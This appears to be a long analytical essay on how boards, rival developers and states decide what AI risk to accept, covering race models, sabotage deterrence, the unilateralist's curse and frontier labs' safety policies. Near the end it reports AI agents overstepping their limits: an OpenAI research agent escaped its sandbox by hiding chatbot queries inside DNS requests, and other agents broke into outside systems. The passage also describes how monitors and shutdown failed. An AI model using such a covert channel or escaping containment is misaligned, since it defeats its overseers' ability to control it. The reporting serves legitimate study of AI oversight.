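The test allows some agreements between people with different beliefs. In another of their examples, an inventor thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of making $10 million, but she doesn't want to risk $1 million of her own money. An investor who puts the chance at only 30% offers the money in return for half the profit. He expects to gain $0.8 million on average and would accept at any chance of success above one in six, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement about the odds.

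The test is practical because it requires knowing only what members want, not what they believe. The chair of a board could ask whether there is any single estimate of the model's abilities at which every director would still vote to release it. But the test is weak because the shared beliefs don't have to be true or even plausible.

Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, shows that careful voting can't always solve the problem. He considers a group whose members each maximise expected utility, using consistent probabilities and utilities. An observer wants to combine their preferences into a single ranking that is consistent in the same way and respects any unanimous preference. Under certain technical assumptions, this is impossible if members differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, unless the observer copies one member's preferences. Under the strongest version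 of the unanimity condition, even that doesn't work.

The two directors illustrate why. If the board averages their utilities, releasing a highly capable model is worth (10 − 20)/2 = −5, and so is releasing a weak one. A board acting on these averages would refuse the release whatever odds it assigned, even though both directors favour it. It must either overrule a unanimous vote or decide by something other than its members' average utilities. Since the directors agree only because they believe different odds, overruling them seems better, or at least the board has good reason to postpone the vote until they have compared their evidence.

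### Groups of language models

Developers increasingly run AI agents in teams, where discussion may shift their choices too. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six language models, first alone and then in groups of two or three that discussed them. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to help others, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion.

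People shift in the same direction in groups, but apparently for a different reason. The researchers found that people in groups pay more attention to the consequences, whereas the models gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between the people involved. So the similar shift is not good evidence that methods for calming human committees would work on groups of models. Also, the dilemmas measured willingness to cause harm for a greater benefit, not willingness to gamble.

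A group of models can also develop a preference that its members did not start with. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. The population settled on a shared name without central direction. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no initial preference between them, so testing a single agent would not have revealed the bias.

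Voting rules would also be less useful in a committee of copies of one model. If the copies give nearly the same answer every time, as several recent models do when choosing between simple gambles, the median copy is about as cautious as the most cautious one, so requiring unanimity would add almost no protection. Discussion might still push the copies further in the direction they already lean, if chance variation led each to raise different arguments for the same conclusion. Mixing models that disagree should help more than adding copies, for the same reason that opposed factions of students moved closer together.

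## Rivalry and decisions taken without the others' consent

A committee reaches a single decision whatever voting rule it uses, but companies and states developing the same technology have no such rule. Each can go ahead without asking the others and has to guess what they will do. Together they may take a risk that each would refuse if it had no rivals, even if they all agree on the odds.

### A race between two developers

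Suppose two equally capable developers are trying to build the same powerful AI system, and each can be careful or fast. Each values winning safely at 1, a safe win by its rival at b (less than 1), and a catastrophe at 0. Careful development carries no risk, but if a fast developer wins, it causes a catastrophe for everyone with probability r.

If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth (1 + b)/2. If only one is fast, it wins the race and can expect 1 − r, while its rival can expect (1 − r)b. If both are fast, each can expect (1 − r)(1 + b)/2. When b is 0.5 and r is 20%, a developer's prospects are:

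| Developer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Fast | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Each developer does better by going fast, whatever the rival does. Both therefore go fast and can expect 0.60 each, although they could expect 0.75 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A developer without a rival would be careful, because it would then get 1 instead of 0.80. Its attitude to risk is the same with or without a rival, so the rivalry alone accounts for the 20% chance of catastrophe.

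A higher risk can make the race easier to stop. Going fast against a careful rival is worthwhile only if r is below (1 − b)/2, which is 25% here. If r is 30%, a lone fast developer can expect only 0.70, so two careful developers have no reason to change. But two fast developers have no reason to change either, since slowing down alone would let the other win. At this risk, a developer should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 78% chance that its rival will be careful too, but at a risk of 50%, a one-in-three chance is enough.

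Inspections can therefore do more when the risk is above the 25% threshold, because a developer that is sure of its rival's restraint has no reason to cheat. Below the threshold, it would cheat even if it were sure of that restraint, so an agreement also needs penalties. Improving the loser's outcome also helps. If b rises from 0.5 to 0.7, for example because the winner promises to share the benefits, the threshold falls to 15% and mutual care becomes stable at a risk of 20%.

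### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a fuller model that allows any number of teams and any level of precautions. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI and avoids disaster with probability equal to its own s. Each team values a safe win by another team at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams, so an enmity of 0.5 corresponds to b = 0.5 in the simpler game.

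Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

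If everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to worry about the second-best team, which can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which that team wouldn't find overtaking worth the extra danger. That level is the leader's advantage in capability divided by e, so a leader with a narrow advantage takes few precautions.

With μ at 2, so that the possible range of capability is twice as large as the boost from dropping all precautions, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

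| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

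Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. But once each team knows its own capability, making that information public can reduce the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

Nobody knows the value of μ for AI, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger each precaution removes. Real developers may convince themselves that their precautions are sufficient, which would increase the danger.

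The result about information doesn't mean that developers should keep everything secret. Although a developer has reason to hurry when it knows a rival is close behind, learning that the rival is being careful can give it reason to slow down. Bostrom makes a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thinks that sharing source code and scientific results could make a race so close that a developer would lose its lead by using any safety method that delayed it, but that openness about safety techniques and goals is probably good.

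### Frustrated laggards and safer technology

Races between states last for years, and the state that is behind may catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a technology grows at random until one of them knows enough to use it safely. Before then, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too.

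President Eisenhower faced this choice during the Cold War. He authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made it easier to stop an invasion quickly, but he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war by accident.

They found that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In the simple two-developer game, developers who trust each other are careful when the risk is 30%, and there is no catastrophe. If researchers then reduce the risk to 20%, going fast becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Both go fast, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 20%.

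In Stafford and colleagues' example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if its chance of disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both can hold back unless the laggard catches up, in which case they deploy the weaker version. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore backfire, although a very large reduction would help. Safety improvements are also more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would deploy the most powerful version anyway.

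The other main finding is that a state that has fallen behind is most dangerous when it strongly fears losing and has a technology that might just work. It is like a runner who is a little way back and may be able to win only by taking a short cut, whereas a runner who is hopelessly behind gives up and one who is level can hope to win honestly. Faced with such a rival, the leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

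A third country might therefore make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as general advice, since a laggard with no chance of winning becomes more dangerous as it starts to catch up. Reducing enmity is a safer policy, because in their model it never increases the risk.

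They concentrate on the least dangerous outcome that the states' incentives allow. States that distrust each other could do worse.

### Is racing in a state's own interest?

People who favour racing often argue that an agreement to stop would collapse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a side months behind on AI as capable as people might never catch up, so each side would be tempted to break a treaty. In 2026 the commentator Hunter Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building a superintelligence would be the same as using it, and the loser could not retaliate. He concluded that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

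*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, replies to both. In its model, nothing changes if neither side builds. Winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, and losing control of the AI is worth −D. A lone builder gains on average only if the chance of losing control is below W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a pause is stable at any risk above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, a pause is stable at any risk above 1%. Ash's 50% is right only if human extinction is no worse than losing to the other side.

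That is a good reply to the claim that a treaty must be unstable, but the result depends on whose interests count. One commenter pointed out that a leader might expect superintelligence to let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. For a leader who cares only about lifespan, the threshold is the 97% from Bostrom's simplest model. Such a leader would rather launch than never launch, even without a rival, so ending the race would not remove the danger.

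*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, models a race between countries in which the careful one can still win. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to safety. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss when the AI arrives. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 4, and a country that keeps to the baseline has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 1.5. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is below 1.5, but mutual restraint is stable if it is above 1.5.

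Another version of the model covers a race that lasts for many rounds, with some benefits from AI along the way. If the shared cost is 1, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 0.5 when the race ends. Suppose each country keeps the same pace throughout. If the race has a 10% chance of ending in each round, restraint is stable as long as it brings at least 0.06 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to bring at least 0.5 more per round. An agreement may therefore be easier to keep while the technology is far off. But it is unclear why restraint would bring more in the meantime, since faster development might produce better products sooner.

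Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's self-interest. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in their model, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. They measure the cost of a catastrophe in multiples of the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

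| Chance of winning by racing against a state that pauses | Value of a safe loss | Pausing together is stable if catastrophe costs more than | A state pauses even if the other races if catastrophe costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 82% | 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 68% | 0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 82% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If extinction is at least twice as bad as victory is good, two equal states can therefore agree to pause in every row of the table. If extinction is nine times as bad, each should pause even if the other state races.

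However, a "pause" in this model means very careful development, not what most people mean by a moratorium. In the first row, a pausing state still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence before its racing rival, and when both pause, one of them still wins safely. A state that stopped altogether would have no chance of winning, so the last column makes stopping unilaterally look better than it is.

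Agreement is harder to reach when states are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both chose the same policy, and other conditions are as in the first row. If a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good, the leader should pause, but the laggard should race whatever the leader does. This matches the earlier result about the frustrated laggard, though the two models make quite different assumptions.

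Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people see the danger as more serious. They cite the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the people who decide may think differently from the public. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that President Trump proclaimed in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

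Rendall and colleagues think that if the United States races, China might overtake it, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the main reason for racing also makes it dangerous. Superintelligence might give its owner a decisive military advantage, but that prospect would give a rival good reason to attack before the owner got it.

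That makes it important to know how decisive the advantage would be. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could find a rival's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks that countermeasures could defeat such attempts. If he is right, the loser would keep its nuclear deterrent, and losing would be much less frightening.

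Aschenbrenner's best argument for racing is that a "healthy lead" would give the United States time to make superintelligence safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a larger advantage takes more precautions, which partly supports his argument. But the leader has to use the time for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that the United States would have to avoid provoking a preventive war during the race, and then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules.

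They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now. But Roussel and colleagues mention that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment. American officials could easily mistake the company's plan for a national strategy. If each government expects the other to race, both may race even though both would rather have been careful.

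### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Some analysts think states could deter each other from racing by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state's bid for AI dominance endangers its rivals. If the state keeps control of its superintelligence, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, through cyberattacks on training runs or, in extreme cases, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

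The two-developer game shows why this could work even if sabotage often fails. Suppose b is 0.5 and r is 20%, so that going fast is the better choice without sabotage. If sabotage of a lone fast developer succeeds, its careful rival wins safely. Being careful becomes the better choice once the chance of successful sabotage is above one in six.

But the threat also has to be believable. Suppose the chance of success is exactly one in six, and an attack might start a war as bad as the catastrophe. The careful developer can expect 0.40 if it does nothing and 0.50 if it attacks and no war follows, so it should attack only if the chance of war is below 20%.

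Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, and they think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they acknowledge that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a state might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly. The threat of attack might therefore become believable only very late in the race.

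States would also have to agree on what counts as a dangerous project. Missiles are fairly easy to count, but AI progress is hard to measure even for the companies making it, so a state could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest clearly communicated steps of escalation, more transparency about data centres, and building them far from cities. These measures would reduce the danger of a mistake or mass civilian deaths, but they require some of the cooperation between rivals that the threats are meant to replace.

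A different approach is to prepare for trouble whoever is ahead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster, partly by developing defences against other states' AI-enabled weapons, rather than on winning or slowing the race. Better defences would make losing less dangerous and so weaken one motive for racing. They might not help much against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

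### When the most optimistic actor decides

Ending the hostility between developers would not remove all of the danger. Suppose five laboratories care only about the common good, and any of them could release a powerful technology that is too dangerous. Each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake and releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten laboratories, it is 65%.

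When any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful actions happen too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, introduces the idea by comparing it to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

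The entry *Unilateralist's curse*, in an online guide to effective altruism, gives the release of rabbits in Australia as an example of the curse. Another example is geoengineering, in which a single country might try to cool the whole planet. Rendall and colleagues apply the idea to superintelligence and cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

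Voting is an effective remedy if the actors will accept the result. If the five laboratories decide by majority, a dangerous release goes ahead only if at least three are wrong, which has a 0.9% chance of happening. Talking may be enough without a vote. Suppose the technology was initially equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each laboratory judges correctly 90% of the time. A laboratory that thinks the technology is safe, and learns that the other four independently disagree, should put the chance that it is safe at about 0.1%.

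If the laboratories can't talk to each other, each can still ask why nobody else has acted. If several others have had the same opportunity, a laboratory should demand stronger evidence before acting than it would if it were the only one able to act. Bostrom and colleagues call their general remedy a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases.

These calculations assume that the laboratories' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same faulty test, they will all be wrong together. The chance of a harmful release is then 10% however many laboratories there are, and a vote does not reduce it. Frontier developers read much of the same research, so the chance for them is probably between 10% and the figure for independent errors. Competition raises the chance by giving each developer a reason to hope that the technology is safe.

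Requiring everyone's agreement would create the opposite problem, because a single mistaken laboratory could block a safe technology, just as one director can block a decision on a board that needs unanimity. Majority voting guards against both problems.

David Hornbein goes further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (2020) and argues that much important progress began with people who ignored their contemporaries' disapproval. He notes that Bostrom and colleagues admitted, in an early version of their paper, that their principle might have required Galileo to obey the Catholic Church. He also cites Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

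People remember the rebels who were right better than those who were wrong, so these examples don't show that most unilateral acts are good. But they do show that a group can be systematically wrong, especially if its members benefit from keeping something quiet. Deferring to colleagues would be a poor rule for an employee who discovers that a company is hiding a danger.

It also matters whether others can correct a mistake. If Galileo had been wrong about the Earth's motion, other astronomers could have corrected him. Nobody could reverse the release of a superintelligence that had escaped human control. The case for deference is therefore weak for publishing an argument and strongest for actions that could irreversibly harm people who have no say in them.

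The unilateralist's curse also affects deterrence by sabotage. If any of five states could attack a project it judged too dangerous, the most alarmed state would decide whether an attack took place.

### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

Developers and governments often justify going ahead with AI by saying that a more reckless rival would otherwise build it. Amodei, for example, argues that stopping would leave authoritarian powers to build it. This can be a good argument, but only under conditions that the people making it rarely state.

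Suppose a developer's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival's would have a 20% chance. If the developer stays out, the rival has a 90% chance of building its system, so the risk is 18%. If the developer builds first and this stops the rival, the risk is 10%, so building is safer. But if the rival had only a 40% chance of building, staying out would be safer, with a risk of 8%.

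Building first may not stop the rival either. In the case where the rival is 90% likely to build, building first has to stop it at least 51% of the time for the total risk to fall. If it never stops the rival, the total risk rises to 26%. The developer's success may also bring in rivals that would otherwise have stayed out, by attracting investors or alarming a foreign government.

A developer that is no safer than its rival can't claim to be reducing the risk of an accident. In the two-developer game, if one developer is going to go fast, the chance of catastrophe is r whether or not the other does too. The second developer's choice only affects who wins. That may still matter a great deal if the rival is a dictatorship, but then the developer is arguing about who should have power, and it needs evidence about how each side would use it.

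Developers are also poor judges of which of them is safest. If five companies each enter the race because they believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong. Each may have honestly compared its own precautions, which it knows in detail, with its rivals' precautions, which it knows little about.

When there are many developers of similar quality, all of them can use the argument as an excuse. If ten companies could each build a dangerous system, any one of them can truthfully say that withdrawing would hardly change the risk, since the other nine would carry on. Yet if all ten withdrew, the risk would disappear. The argument is therefore a reason not to withdraw alone, but not a reason to oppose a rule that would stop all ten.

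A company that says it is racing only because others would do worse should want a binding limit on everyone, provided it trusts the enforcement. If it would keep racing after its rivals had stopped, that is not its real reason. Lobbying against any common limit, however well enforced, would be evidence that it has another reason.

The argument for entering a race can also fail if a developer drops precautions to stay competitive. A developer with a 10% risk may be right to enter a race against a rival with a 20% risk that is 90% likely to build. But the developer's own risk rises if it then drops precautions to keep up, for example under a company policy that allows this when rivals do the same. Once that risk passes 18% (90% of 20%), the world would be safer if the developer had stayed out.

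## How AI developers have decided what risk to accept

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since built far more capable models. Their written policies and what they did when things went wrong in 2026 are better evidence of how much risk they accept than their leaders' estimates of the danger, which reveal little about it.

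### What the estimates can't tell us

In a 2023 interview, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. He included misuse and conflict between states, as well as models going wrong by themselves, so the range covers some disasters that most people would survive. News reports often misdescribe it as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%, but that the likely benefits outweighed it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, declined to give a number in 2025 but called the chance non-zero and probably non-negligible.

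Researchers outside company leadership are worried too. In late 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they invited. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16%. Another group, chosen at random, estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10% and mean 19%.

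Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. If a few words can double the median, the difference between one executive's 10% and another's 20% means little. The survey is also three years old, and AI has improved greatly since then.

It is even harder to find out what risk people would accept. Most Americans in the poll mentioned earlier wanted superintelligence to be demonstrably safe first, but we don't know whether they would call a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster safe. Aaronson's 2% is a limit on the risk he would accept, but the executives gave only estimates of the danger.

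Even a precise estimate of the total danger wouldn't show whether a company was raising or lowering it. Suppose two chief executives both think the chance of catastrophe is 20%. One thinks it would be 22% if their company shut down, and the other thinks it would be 15%. Both would give an interviewer the same figure, although the first believes their company is reducing the risk and the second believes theirs is adding to it.

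Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how people build the technology, and that the right choices could make it very small. That is a fair point, but it means an executive's estimate of the risk is partly a prediction of how well their own company will behave. Most people predict that they will behave better than they do, so an executive could underestimate the risk without being dishonest.

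### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for dangerous models, in 2023. In the version in force in 2025 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), the company committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

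Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise in anticipation of it.

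The policy replaces the old promise with commitments that depend on what competitors do. It defines "highly capable" models as those that could replace all of the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
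| Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor can't show that its model is safe | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

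Anthropic has promised least for the situation in the last row, which is the one that people worried about a race fear most. The commitment in the first row may seldom apply, because the company needs clear evidence that nobody is close behind. The commitment in the second row is more useful, because a public promise to match careful rivals could help build the trust that mutual restraint depends on.

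Anthropic presents the change as a response to rivalry, and its timing and content fit that explanation. But a company that found pauses too expensive would want the same freedom. There is also a technical explanation, since Anthropic says it can no longer specify far in advance which tests would show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards would be enough. All three explanations could be true, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

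The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of a model's risks is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the trust that generally elects most of the board's members. But if a decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the assessment. This is a good rule, because that argument is easy to abuse and any of the four can block a decision that relies on it. The rule is weakened because the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, and so might decide whether their own decision needs the extra approval. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, without the trust's consent.

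OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. A group of senior staff advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership decides, and a safety committee of the board can reverse the decision. Since April 2025, the framework has also had a clause about rivals. When OpenAI announced that version, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

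OpenAI attached four conditions to this. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. On its own, the last condition would allow a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of people who tried to use its model for a serious attack, and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could reduce its figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival.

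Whether this would make the world more dangerous depends on whether the same attackers can get past both companies' safeguards. If attackers try both models, and success with one is independent of success with the other, their chance of succeeding with at least one would rise from 50.5% to 70%. If everyone who could get past OpenAI's weaker safeguards could already get past the rival's, the chance would stay at 50%. So OpenAI couldn't justify the change just by saying that the rival's model already allows such attacks. It would also need evidence about how many of the attackers who could get past its weaker safeguards could already get past the rival's.

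Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a looser version of the same idea. In the February 2025 edition, the company said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. When a model comes close to a dangerous level of capability, internal councils review the response plan. A September 2025 revision extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

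Anthropic's policy is vague about how much risk it allows. It defines "double the rate of progress" with a numerical example, in which a ninefold yearly improvement becomes an 81-fold one, but for safety it requires a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained. One executive might take that to mean a 1% chance of catastrophe and another a one-in-a-million chance. Board members could approve a model unanimously without agreeing on how much risk they had accepted.

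### OpenAI stops, twice

OpenAI's first warning in the summer of 2026 came when its own staff used a model designed for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, describes new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed and that led it to pause access to the model. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In early August it found preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

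On 18 August, the company described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also began monitoring much more of its training, and this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. If the monitors raised a top-priority alarm and staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

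Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development if a model reached the Critical level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said only that Astra might be at that level, and it let some training continue under tighter security. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when the dangers were largely theoretical. Rules written for hypothetical models may well need revising once real ones exist, but they don't constrain a company very much if it can revise them just as they start to limit what it does.

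The new alarm procedure failed its first serious test. On 20 September, an OpenAI research agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post. Ordinary searches didn't work, so it looked for a way out of its restricted environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) explains that the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It got help from a public chatbot by hiding questions in requests for addresses. It first asked for the capital of France to check that the channel worked.

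The journalist 罗 (2026) reports in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* that monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. Staff were confused about whether to stop the run, and somebody shut it down by hand after two and a half hours, five times as long as the August rule allowed for checking an alarm. OpenAI later found that its agents had contacted outside services earlier by the same route, and that the monitor for unusual DNS traffic did not cover this environment.

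OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. This was its second pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" when OpenAI weighed this against unauthorised behaviour.

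In November the company set out its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, reports that training now takes place offline, that the system automatically stops a job if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35-second cutoff would not have helped much in September, because most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. The automatic stop, if it works this time, matters more because it does not depend on an order.

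Overconfidence in the safeguards is the most natural explanation for what went wrong on 20 September. OpenAI had recently tightened its security, and it evidently believed that the agent couldn't reach the internet and that the shutdown would work. The two-hour confusion could also have come from diffusion of responsibility, with everyone waiting for someone else to stop an expensive run, but unclear instructions and lack of practice would explain it just as well. The timeline contains no sign that anyone knowingly took the risk.

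Rivalry is a weaker explanation for the pauses, because OpenAI stopped alone and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. They look more like a response to blame. The agents had entered the systems of identifiable outside organisations, including government websites, and the company's president was about to attend a White House event on AI. A company can therefore stop sooner over an intrusion that makes the news than over a much larger danger that is only estimated.

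OpenAI may also have had less to lose than usual from a pause. Siddiqui (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Stopping some training could have freed capacity for existing customers. There is no evidence that this was the reason for the pause, and the incidents alone were serious enough to justify one. Siddiqui also mentions resignations and public warnings from former researchers, which would have put pressure on the leadership too.

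### METR checks Anthropic's claim of low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's own models in 186 pages. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, bases its argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from less pervasive misalignment. The report concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low.

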